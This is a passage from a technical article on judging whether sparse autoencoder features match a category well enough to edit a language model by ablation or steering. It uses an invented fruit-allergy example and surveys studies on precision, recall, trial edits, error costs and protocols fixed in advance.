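Klotz and colleagues allowed a group of up to three features for each attribute of a bird or object in a scene. The groups had higher F1 scores than the best single features for all four types of SAE, on both sets of images, and a β of 0.5 in step 2 usually worked best. But the groups did much worse than classifiers trained on the image model's full activations, so a few features didn't capture all the information.

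For the fruit category, the method first picks the general feature, then one for bananas and then one for citrus. The banana feature adds five false alarms, such as passages about banana-shaped objects, and the citrus feature adds ten, mostly about cleaning products. On the test set of 1,000 fruit passages and 1,000 others, the results are:

| Group | Fruit passages on which it fires | Other passages on which it fires | F1 on the test set | Precision if 1% of text is about fruit | F1 if 1% of text is about fruit |
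|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 800 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Fruit, banana | 870 | 25 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Fruit, banana, citrus | 930 | 35 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

Recall rises from 0.80 to 0.93, while the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 3.5%. At a base rate of 1%, precision is

0.01 × 0.93 ÷ (0.01 × 0.93 + 0.99 × 0.035) = 0.21

In 100,000 passages, the two extra features would fire on another 130 about fruit and another 1,485 about something else, so only about 8% of the additional passages would be about fruit.

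Where the method stops therefore depends on the base rate. On the balanced test set, F1 rises with each addition, so the method keeps all three features. If the editor weights the passages to match a base rate of 1%, F1 falls when the banana feature is added, so the method stops with only the general feature. An editor who cares more about recall, perhaps because of the allergy, could use F-beta with β = 2 in step 3. Adding the banana feature then raises the score slightly, from 0.590 to 0.592, and adding the citrus feature lowers it to 0.554.

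Adding features to a group can never lower its recall or its false-alarm rate, since the group still fires wherever it did before. Each new feature also has fewer missed members left to match, so a chance match is more likely. Zhang and colleagues add a feature only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03, which would help keep out features with a trivial benefit. As with a single feature, the editor needs fresh examples to measure the final group. Annotators can usefully label passages where the banana or citrus feature fires but the general one doesn't, because these show directly what the additions contribute.

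If false alarms are the bigger problem, the editor can instead require several features to fire together. This can only lower recall, but it may raise precision a great deal. Zhang and colleagues tested one SAE on photographs of ten kinds of object. Its best single feature for the tench, a freshwater fish, had an F1 of 0.446, and requiring five features to fire together raised the F1 to 0.768. Requiring both the fruit feature and a food feature might exclude the news about Apple's revenue. Ordinary ablation would still act wherever the fruit feature fires, so the editor would have to apply the edit only where both features fire.

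## Whether a good match predicts a clean edit

Precision and recall describe when a feature fires, but an edit changes the model's output. A feature that fires on all the right passages may still have little effect on it, or an unwanted one. What a good match guarantees depends first on whether the editor ablates the feature or steers with it.

### Which passages an edit can reach

Ablation subtracts fᵢ(x)dᵢ from a token's state x, so it leaves x unchanged where the feature is inactive (fᵢ(x) = 0). If the feature is inactive on every token in a text, the model's output is also unchanged.

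For the invented fruit feature, at a base rate of 1%, ablation directly changes 2,780 of 100,000 passages, and 71% of those (1 − precision) aren't about fruit. It leaves 20% of the fruit passages (1 − recall) unchanged. The remaining 97,020 passages aren't about fruit and don't activate the feature, so ablation can't cause side effects in them.

This guarantee holds only if the editor subtracts the feature's contribution from x itself, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) do in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Some code instead replaces x with the SAE's reconstruction, which changes every token by dropping whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

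Editing a feature where it fires once near the start of a document can change the model's predictions all the way to the end, because later tokens take in information from earlier ones. When the model is writing, one different word can change the rest of the answer. The feature may also fire on words the model has just written, so an editor should measure precision and recall on the model's answers as well as its prompts.

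Steering, by contrast, changes all 100,000 passages, including the ones about late trains, whatever the feature's precision and recall. With a negative α, it pushes the state away from fruit even in passages that have no fruit to remove, so it isn't a mild form of ablation. An editor could limit steering to the passages that ablation changes by adding the direction only where the feature fires.

### How large the effect is

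Even for ablation, precision counts the passages that change and ignores how much they change. Suppose that the average effect on a changed non-member is k times the average effect on a changed member. With precision P, the share of the total effect that falls outside the category is

(1 − P)k ÷ (P + (1 − P)k)

For the fruit feature, this is 20% if k is 0.1, 71% if k is 1, and 88% if k is 3. The weighted precision of 0.57 from the section on weak activations amounts to assuming that the effect is proportional to the activation.

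The true effect also depends on how sensitive the output is to the feature's direction. Let F be some output, such as the log-probability that the next word is "mango", and let g(x) be its gradient, a list of how fast F changes with each entry of x. For a small edit to one token,

change in F ≈ −fᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · g(x))

Labelled examples provide fᵢ(x) but no information about dᵢ · g(x), which may be large, zero or opposite to the sign one would expect from the label.

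Guo and colleagues prove that more observations of the same kind generally can't fill this gap. Their argument works even when x has only two entries. If the second entry is 0 on every natural input, the output formulas 3x₁ and 3x₁ + 5x₂ fit the observations equally well. But an edit that adds 1 to the second entry leaves 3x₁ unchanged and raises 3x₁ + 5x₂ by 5. In general, activations and outputs on natural text don't determine the effect of an edit that moves the state in a direction in which it doesn't vary on natural text.

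The gradient supplies the missing information and takes one backward pass per prompt to compute. Guo and colleagues tested this on eleven tasks with SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall for 91% to 97% of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. A straight-line fit between the feature's activation and the output was right for only 17% to 35%. This fit used only the last token of each prompt, so it could miss the effect of ablating a feature that fires earlier.

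In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature whose activations were most strongly associated with the output barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter of the size. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

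### Detecting a subject and writing about it

A feature can activate when the model reads about a subject, or push the model to write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature a score for each role. Both scores start from the 20 tokens ranked highest when the model's final layer is applied directly to the feature's direction.

The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and greatly amplify the feature. They take the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

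(1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this quantity when they amplify the feature.

Of 6,800 features scored in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 100 from each layer, most had a high value on one score and nearly zero on the other, or low values on both. High input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores in the last third. For example, a feature in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this feature, the model wrote fluently about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

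Even the few features that scored high on both were awkward to steer with. Amplifying one for "contact" made the model write about "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without selection, a steered text contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the feature's listed tokens. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference. They also used AxBench, a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent:

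| Method, on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The reported two- to threefold gain compares the study's filtered results with previously published ones. Compared with the study's own unfiltered measurement, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 in one layer and 1.2 in the other. The filter also works by dropping concepts whose features score badly, so it doesn't help someone who needs to edit a particular concept, such as fruit, if that concept is dropped.

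The input score compares a feature's activating tokens with the tokens its direction promotes, so it doesn't measure how well the feature matches a category. A feature that fires just before a fruit word could score zero and still have excellent precision and recall over whole sentences. The results therefore show that an editor should look at where in the sentence a feature fires, but not that features with a good match steer badly. If the fruit feature fires only on "mango" itself, ablating it can't stop the model from writing that first "mango", though it may affect what follows. A feature that fires on "ripe" in "He peeled a ripe mango" is a better candidate for the allergy edit.

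In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) label features based on their effects. One method lists the tokens that the feature's direction favors, as described above. Another amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then writes a label from either list.

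Two tests compared output-based labels with ordinary ones. In the input test, a model used the label to write five sentences meant to activate the feature and five neutral ones, and the label passed if the first five had the higher average activation. In the output test, a judge read the label and three sets of generated text, then had to pick the set produced by amplifying the feature. Ordinary labels usually did better on the input test, and output-based labels usually did better on the output test. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both.

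One feature in the study fires on text about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war. A label for the first and a label for the second together suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to infer from either label alone. Among 100 features whose two labels had each passed both tests, the labels were similar for 41 and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 46, one label was a broader version of the other or added a different aspect.

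The same method helped activate features that had seemed dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 Gemma 2 2B features that had no recorded activations and fed the model prompts built from the features' output-based labels and tokens. The prompts activated 62% of the features that read the model's main running state, but only 9% of those that read the output of a single component in a layer. Most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and one token, so the features might still never fire on ordinary text.

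### Well-matched features that never fire

Some studies match a feature to a concept by comparing their directions, without checking when the feature fires. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this method on a small artificial model whose true features were known. The model compresses 32 features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature pointed in nearly the same or opposite direction (an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90).

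The good SAE recovered all 22, but two of the matched SAE features never fired in 500 tests with the true feature present. The poor SAE recovered 18, of which three never fired. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of 77% for an earlier run of the poor SAE. That run had 17 silent matches out of 22, but most of the 22 had not reached the 0.90 bar.)

This happens because the two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, as described at the start. An SAE feature that applies a ReLU to h fires when the first feature is present, because h is positive, and stays at zero when the second is present. Its direction still matches both, apart from the sign. In one such pair, the SAE feature fired every time for one true feature and never for the other. Ablating it had no effect on the second feature, but steering with a negative coefficient raised the second feature's output 310 times as much as it changed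 the other outputs on average.

A recall test would have identified these silent features. They are a reason to check a feature's activations before ablating it. They also suggest that recall is a poor predictor of how well a feature steers, since a feature with zero recall could still be excellent for steering.

Bal also matched 83 concepts to features in an SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven matches passed a lower threshold of 0.5, but one of the seven features never fired on its concept. The test used only eight prompts per concept and recorded activations only at the last token, so that feature might well fire on other prompts or at earlier tokens.

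### Predicting side effects before steering

If the match doesn't predict what steering will do, other properties of a feature might. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, adding each feature's direction at the last token of various contexts. A clean feature should be stable, which is Duan's term for having a similar effect on the output in every context. It should also have few side effects, measured by how many features it disturbs in a later layer relative to the size of its effect on the output.

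Duan tried to predict these results from statistics available before any steering: the geometry of the feature's direction, how often it fires, which features fire with it, and how strongly its direction affects the output directly. In cross-validation, the rank correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.40 to 0.59 for stability and 0.38 to 0.63 for the number of later features that moved. Gemma 2 2B had the lowest correlation on both.

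Duan then ranked features that the predictor hadn't seen, took 25 to 32 from each end of the ranking, and steered with them in new contexts:

| Model | Stability, predicted clean vs. messy | Side effects, predicted clean vs. messy | Reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs. 0.538 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 vs. 0.803 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 | Stability only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 vs. 0.214 | 0.433 vs. 0.450 | Side effects only, and small |
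| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 vs. 0.212 | 0.209 vs. 0.281 | Side effects only |

The screen helped in some way in every model, but no single statistic was the best predictor in all four. An editor would have to fit a new predictor for each model and SAE, which means steering with a few hundred features first. That may be worthwhile for someone planning many edits, but hardly for someone planning only one. Duan's measure of side effects also counts changes in later features, which may not make the text worse.

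In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used the geometry of features to predict how hard they are to steer with. They selected features related to refusing harmful requests and found the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 prompts. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between this crowding and the coefficient was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and −0.51 in layer 22 of the 2B model, but only −0.13 two layers later, where it could be due to chance. The correlation was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and in Qwen3 8B it was about zero among the features that achieved the ten-point increase.

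Adding one direction also adds a little of every direction close to it. When these neighbors also promote refusal, they strengthen the edit. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbors of easily steered features were more than three times as aligned with refusal as the neighbors of difficult ones. The same overlap could cause side effects, which they didn't measure. In Duan's results for GPT-2 small, more crowded features tended to disturb more later features, with a rank correlation of 0.47. An easily steered feature may therefore be a worse choice for a clean edit, although neither study tested both properties together.

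### Different strengths and combinations

Researchers often check a label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that other strengths can contradict the result. They studied a feature in Qwen3 1.7B with the label "AI self-disclaimer", because it fires on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model about its identity 96 times at each of five strengths:

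| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

For scale, the model's state has an average length of about 1,577. If the feature simply produced disclaimers, turning it up shouldn't have removed them. At +500 the model instead began to write like a philosopher, pondering "the nature of thought". But only 12 of the 96 answers passed a strict check for repetition, compared with 89 without steering.

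A feature with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. A coefficient of −200 lowered the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97% to 61% and raised the share that spoke as "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal, and 89% of answers passed the repetition check. The researchers screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They don't conclude from this that such switches are rare, because pushes strong enough to change Qwen's style had already made its text repetitive.

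Their results on combinations matter to anyone who edits a group of features, such as the ones for fruit, bananas and citrus. They took three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Steering against one of them at −500 left answers to unrelated requests intact. Steering against all three turned 7 of 72 such answers into templates full of meaningless codes, including a recipe for "TOMOATO SOUP". The same thing happened in 6 of 2,400 answers when they pushed the model about as far in random directions, and in none of 360 answers with five other sets of three features.

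Editing several features together may therefore cause harm even if editing each one alone does not. These pushes were strong and applied to every token, so ablating fruit features only at the few places where they fire should be much gentler. An editor would still need to test the whole group.

### A necessary screen or a poor guide

One view is that editors must check the match first, because a feature that fires on the wrong things can't give a clean edit. The opposing view is that a feature's activations predict the effects of editing it so poorly that editors should choose features by those effects from the start.

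Features that matched known biological functions had fairly specific effects in one model of gene activity in cells, but not in another. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) ablated matched SAE features and compared the disruption at genes with the matching function to the disruption at other genes. In Geneformer, the median ratio was 2.36, and 60% of features exceeded 2. In scGPT, the median ratio was 0.98, and none of the 50 features exceeded 2.

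Most of the other evidence favors the second view. Huang and colleagues had found that choosing neurons by their labels usually worked no better for interventions than choosing at random. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports on 300 features that fired often enough and whose activations correlated with whether the model answered correctly. Ablating them one at a time had a negligible effect on the model's accuracy and on how well its confidence matched its accuracy.

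In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) ranked features by how differently they activate on two kinds of text. They then built 32 sets, each combining the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of these sets steered better than the original top 100. A few could have done so by luck, but a ranking that reliably reflected steering effects would be hard to beat with random substitutions.

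Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and compared how well labels predicted their features' activations with how well the features steered the model. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the SAE with better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they used only the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next word, the relationship disappeared.

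None of these studies measured precision and recall against a written category and then ablated the same features. Many tested steering, and Wang and colleagues compared averages for whole SAEs. The studies are good evidence that activations don't identify the features with the strongest effects, but weaker evidence about whether precision and recall predict the damage from an ablation, which does depend on the match according to the derivation above.

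Whether a good match predicts a clean edit therefore depends on the edit. Ablation requires checking the match first, because ablating a feature can't affect category members on which it is inactive. Low precision is a warning but doesn't rule a feature out, since some false positives may be too weak to matter. Even high recall and precision can't guarantee success, because the model may represent the same information in other features, as it does after absorption. Steering on every token doesn't require a good match, and an editor would do better to start with features that strongly affect the output. The match is still useful for restricting steering to the right passages.

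### A small trial edit

The two kinds of evidence meet in a trial edit, in which the editor applies the planned change to a few hundred held-out texts and compares the outputs with the originals. For an ablation of the fruit feature, the texts fall into these groups:

| Text | What should happen | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit, and the feature fires | The model writes less about fruit | The feature only detects fruit, or other features make up for its loss |
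| Fruit, but the feature is silent | Nothing changes | There is a mistake in the code |
| Near-misses on which the feature fires, such as Apple's revenue | The answer stays as good as before | The false alarms cause real damage |
| Unrelated text on which the feature is silent | Nothing changes | There is a mistake in the code |

The two groups of texts where the feature doesn't fire need only a few examples each, because their results already follow from the derivation. The editor can draw the rest of the examples from texts where the feature fires. Testing an edit that steers on every token requires a much larger and more varied set of unrelated texts, because the edit changes all of them.

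The texts should include requests that don't mention fruit but lead the model to write about it, such as "Suggest a healthy snack". The feature may fire only during the answer to such a request, so the editor should sort the texts by whether the feature fires on the request or on either version of the answer. Annotators then judge whether each answer mentions fruit and whether it is good, without knowing which answers come from the edited model. The editor should have the model always pick its most likely next word, because otherwise two answers may differ by chance alone.

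A more sensitive measure compares the model's predictions for the next token. If p(t) is the probability of token t before the edit and p′(t) the probability after it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) ÷ p′(t))

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set the steering strength for each feature so that the divergence was the same, which makes comparisons between features fairer. An editor choosing between two fruit features could do the same to see which removes more of the fruit concept at equal divergence.

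The trial also needs a control. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares ablating selected features with ablating the same number of random ones. For a single fruit feature, good controls would be other features that fire about as often and as strongly. If ablating those reduces mentions of fruit just as much, the effect isn't specific to the chosen feature. For steering, the editor can add random directions of the same length as a control.

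An editor should test several steering strengths, choosing one on one set of prompts and measuring its effects on another, as Wang and colleagues do. Simple checks for broken text aren't enough. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that a detector for repeated words and very short answers flagged no problems in some settings where the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. Counting distinct words or reading a sample of the answers would reveal the drop.

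Even if none of 300 near-misses gets worse, the 95% Wilson interval for the rate of harm still extends to 1.3%. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the label is right. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that steering can show that a direction controls a behavior without showing that the model itself uses that direction to represent the concept. Control may be all an editor needs, but the trial is evidence of it only for the edit strengths and kinds of text tested.

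## Deciding whether to edit: a worked case

After these tests, the editor must decide what to do with the fruit feature, whose figures are still invented. If 1% of passages are about fruit, ordinary ablation changes 80% of them, but about 71% of all the passages it changes are about something else.

One alternative is to ablate the feature only where its activation is high, for example above 1.5. If activation exceeds 1.5 on 70% of fruit passages and 0.2% of the others, precision rises to 0.78 at the same base rate.

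Another is to ablate the group of three features for fruit, bananas and citrus. In 100,000 passages, the choices compare as follows:

| Edit | Fruit passages changed | Fruit passages missed | Other passages changed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – |
| Fruit feature, any activation | 800 | 200 | 1,980 | 0.29 |
| Fruit feature, activation above 1.5 | 700 | 300 | 198 | 0.78 |
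| Group of three, any activation | 930 | 70 | 3,465 | 0.21 |

### What each error costs

The best choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, recommends giving each kind of error an explicit cost and using the base rate expected in practice. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs m, then

total cost = m × misses + false alarms

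| Edit | m = 0.1 | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Fruit feature, any activation | 2,000 | 2,180 | 3,980 | 5,980 |
| Fruit feature, activation above 1.5 | 228 | 498 | 3,198 | 6,198 |
| Group of three, any activation | 3,472 | 3,535 | 4,165 | 4,865 |

The thresholded edit has the lowest weighted error of the four options for any m between about 0.28 and 14. An editor who must not harm other content might set m at 0.1, and should then leave the model alone. One who must remove nearly every mention of fruit might set it at 20 and choose the group. Ordinary ablation of the single feature never has the lowest weighted error, and when the two errors are equally bad, its weighted error is more than twice that of doing nothing.

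An edit saves m for each fruit passage it changes and costs 1 for each other passage. It therefore beats doing nothing when

m > (1 − precision) ÷ precision

This gives about 2.5 for ordinary ablation and 0.28 for the thresholded edit.

The base rate can change the decision as much as the penalties can. If a fifth of a recipe assistant's text were about fruit, ordinary ablation would have a precision of 0.91, and the group would have the lowest penalty even at m = 1. This assumes the false-alarm rates stay the same, which is doubtful if the features also respond to cooking.

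Many papers use F-beta to express the same preference. It comes from C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook *Information retrieval*, where β describes a user who attaches "ß times as much importance to recall as precision". In terms of individual errors, however, the weight is β². Ferrer shows this by rewriting the formula as

1 − F-beta = (β² × misses + false alarms) ÷ (β² × members + firings)

With β = 2, a miss counts as much as four false alarms. The numerator of 1 − F-beta is the weighted error total with m = β², and the denominator grows with the number of firings. If two detectors have the same weighted error total, the one that fires more often gets the higher F-beta, even though firing more often is not a benefit in itself.

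Choosing by F-beta can lead to the wrong fruit edit. At m = 12, the thresholded edit has a cost of 3,798 and an F-beta score of 0.71, while the group edit has a higher cost, 4,305, but also a higher score, 0.74. An editor who can estimate m is better off comparing the costs directly.

### From changed passages to harmed ones

These totals treat every changed passage outside the category as equally harmed, but a weak activation may do little damage when the editor removes it. Suppose a trial edit shows that only a tenth of the false alarms below 1.5 make an answer worse, while all those above it do. Ordinary ablation would then cost 200m + 376, compared with 300m + 198 for the thresholded edit, and would be the cheaper of the two once m exceeded 1.8 instead of 18. (This also assumes that ablation works on fruit passages with weak activations.)

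The totals are also correct only if ablating the feature removes the fruit content. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a similar assumption on two small Pythia models. The researchers used separate sets of text for training the SAEs, matching features to tokens and testing the ablations. They matched each feature to the next token that was most overrepresented where the feature was active, and selected the features with the strongest matches. They then checked whether ablating a feature worsened predictions of its matched token more than predictions of other text.

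Editing had a specific effect for 45% of 405 strongly matched features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about as active but matched other tokens. A strong match therefore makes a specific effect much more likely, but far from certain. The test may also have missed some effects. In the larger model, it often found no effect even for directions chosen for their influence on the token. In the smaller model, it detected an effect for 90% of such directions and 40% of the matched features.

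### Four options

Four kinds of result point to different choices:

| Option | Results that point to it |
|---|---|
| Ablate the feature wherever it fires | Recall is high, precision at the real base rate is high enough for the costs, and the feature passes most minimal pairs |
| Ablate it only above a threshold | Most false alarms are weak, while most members activate the feature strongly |
| Ablate a group of features | Misses are expensive, and other features fire on the missed members without adding too many false alarms |
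| Use another method | False alarms persist at high thresholds, no small group covers the misses, or a trial edit has little effect |

Some evidence suggests that a single well-matched feature can be enough. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. They ranked the matches by F1, adjusted to a base rate of one in 1,000, and dropped features with little direct effect on the output. Steering with the remaining features worked nearly as well as LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights, but less well than asking for the subject in the prompt. Features selected without the output filter also tended to make the model write about their tags. This counts against the view that the match is a poor guide to steering, but the experiment tested adding a subject, and the fruit editor wants to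 remove one.

In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For each input, they calculated the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature fired. If this share was above a cutoff, they clamped all the selected features to a negative value on every token. Otherwise, they made no edit. The cutoff was the 95th percentile of the same share on Wikipedia text.

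The test used multiple-choice questions that the original model always answered correctly. After the edit, the model got 30% of the biology questions right, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With an earlier method that clamps features wherever they are active, the model still got 59% right. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed at about 99% with both methods. The two methods also differ in how they select features, so the cutoff may not explain the whole improvement.

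A 95th-percentile cutoff would be too low for the fruit edit because it would flag about 5% of the text that the editor wants to keep. At a base rate of 1%, precision could then be no higher than 0.17, even with perfect recall. A false-alarm rate of 0.2% requires a cutoff at the 99.8th percentile, and the editor would need several thousand ordinary passages to set it reliably.

The main alternative to SAE features is a supervised probe, a classifier trained on the model's full activations. A linear probe has a weight vector w, and if w has length one, the editor can remove the part of x that lies along it:

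x′ = x − (w · x)w

Unlike a feature's activation, w · x is almost never exactly zero, so this edit changes nearly every token unless the editor applies it only where the probe detects fruit.

Probes often recognise a category better than single features do, but the model may not use the information a probe detects. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the 16 SAE features most closely aligned with the probe's direction flipped 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Ablating 16 features that were both aligned with the probe and important to the answer according to its gradient flipped 13%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. An editor shouldn't choose features just because they align with a good probe, and should also test any edit along the probe's own direction.

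A probe can also help set the strength of a feature edit. *ESSI* (2026) removes concepts from an image generator by editing groups of features, and uses a probe to find a strength at which the concept is no longer recognisable in the activations. Later layers can restore the concept, so the researchers also check the generated images.

For an editor who considers the two errors about equally bad, the fruit results favor ablation above 1.5. For the allergy edit, none of these ablations is safe enough on its own, because even the group of three leaves 7% of fruit passages unchanged, and one of those could contain a dangerous recipe. The editor should use another method, such as checking the ingredients of every finished recipe, and could keep the feature edit as an extra precaution.

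### A protocol with rules fixed in advance

It helps to set the criteria before testing a feature, because an editor who has spent weeks on the tests may be tempted to accept a disappointing result. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) did this in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They studied a model that estimates the direction a neutrino came from, using the flashes of light it causes in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained an SAE with 1,024 features and looked for ones that matched physical concepts.

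They divided a million simulated events into five separate sets. The largest, with 75% of the events, was for training the SAE, and another 10% was for checking its reconstructions. The remaining sets were for finding candidate features (7%), validating them (6%) and testing interventions (2%). A feature then had to pass three tests:

1. *Association.* The feature must separate members of the category from non-members with an AUC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set. The researchers then measure it again on the validation set, without choosing a new feature or adjusting any threshold.
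2. *Selectivity.* The researchers compare members and non-members that are alike in other respects, such as the amount of light and the number of recorded pulses. The feature must still separate them.
3. *Causal relevance.* Removing the feature must change the model's output by more than a fixed minimum. The effect must be at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 control features that fire about as often, and it must be specific to the category.

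One category was "clean" events, in which few of the pulses are of a kind prone to noise. These are four of the candidates on the discovery set:

| Feature | AUC | Lowest AUC after matching | Clean events among its top 1% of activations, relative to their base rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 15.4 times | Accepted |
| 1006 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 14.9 times | Reported separately as a weaker match |
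| 946 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 15.2 times | Rejected |
| 973 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.1 times | Rejected as a match |

Feature 946 fires on only 1.4% of events and, after matching, separates clean events from the others no better than chance, even though its strongest activations look as good as feature 640's.

Removing feature 640, the best match, increased the error in the estimated direction by 0.03 degrees, about the same as removing a control feature, but removing feature 973, which had failed as a match, increased it by 11 to 15 degrees on clean events. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the size of the model's error from the same internal state. Removing feature 640 raised the predicted error by roughly a third, and this held in all four SAEs they had trained from different random starting points.

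Whether a feature matters depends on the output being tested. A fruit feature might affect the snacks a model suggests but not its advice on pruning apple trees, so the editor should try the edit on the kind of request whose responses they want to change.

Language has no fixed list of properties to match on, but minimal pairs can do the same job as the selectivity test. Before labelling the final test set, the fruit editor could write down these rules:

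- The lower end of the 95% interval for precision must be at least 0.50.
- At most 10 of 100 membership pairs may activate the feature above the threshold on both sentences.
- Where the feature fires above the threshold, the trial edit must at least halve the mentions of fruit, and must reduce them more than ablating any of 20 control features does.

The thresholded edit doesn't yet pass. Its false-alarm rate of 0.2% comes from 2 of 1,000 passages. The Wilson interval for that rate runs from 0.05% to 0.73%, so with a recall of 0.70, precision could be between 0.49 and 0.93. The editor also chose the threshold of 1.5 after seeing these passages.

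A sample of 200 new firings above 1.5 would settle whether the feature is precise enough. If 156 were about fruit, the interval would be 0.72 to 0.83, and the edit would pass the first rule. The editor should also rerun the pairs at the 1.5 threshold. At a threshold of zero, the feature fired on both sentences in 30 of them, and nobody has checked how many of those activations exceed 1.5. If the feature passes both rules and then the trial, the editor should do the thresholded ablation. If it fails, the editor should look for another feature or method rather than relax the rules.

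### What a report of fit should state

Someone else should be able to check the decision, or reuse the measurements for an edit with different costs. A report needs to include:

- the purpose of the edit, the written rule for the category, who labelled the examples and how often they agreed;
- the model, layer, SAE and feature, the pooling method, and the thresholds used for the test and the edit;
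- precision and recall, with their definitions, sample sizes, intervals and the base rate;
- the results on minimal pairs and disputed sentences, and the number of sentences left out;
- how many features the editor searched and which data were used only for the final test, since common ways of selecting features don't control the share of false discoveries, as *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out;
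- the exact edit, its effects in the trial and the controls, preferably of more than one kind, because a single matched control is too little to establish specificity, according to *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026), a study of a model for brain recordings;
- the cost of each error, the rules set in advance, and the candidates that failed them.
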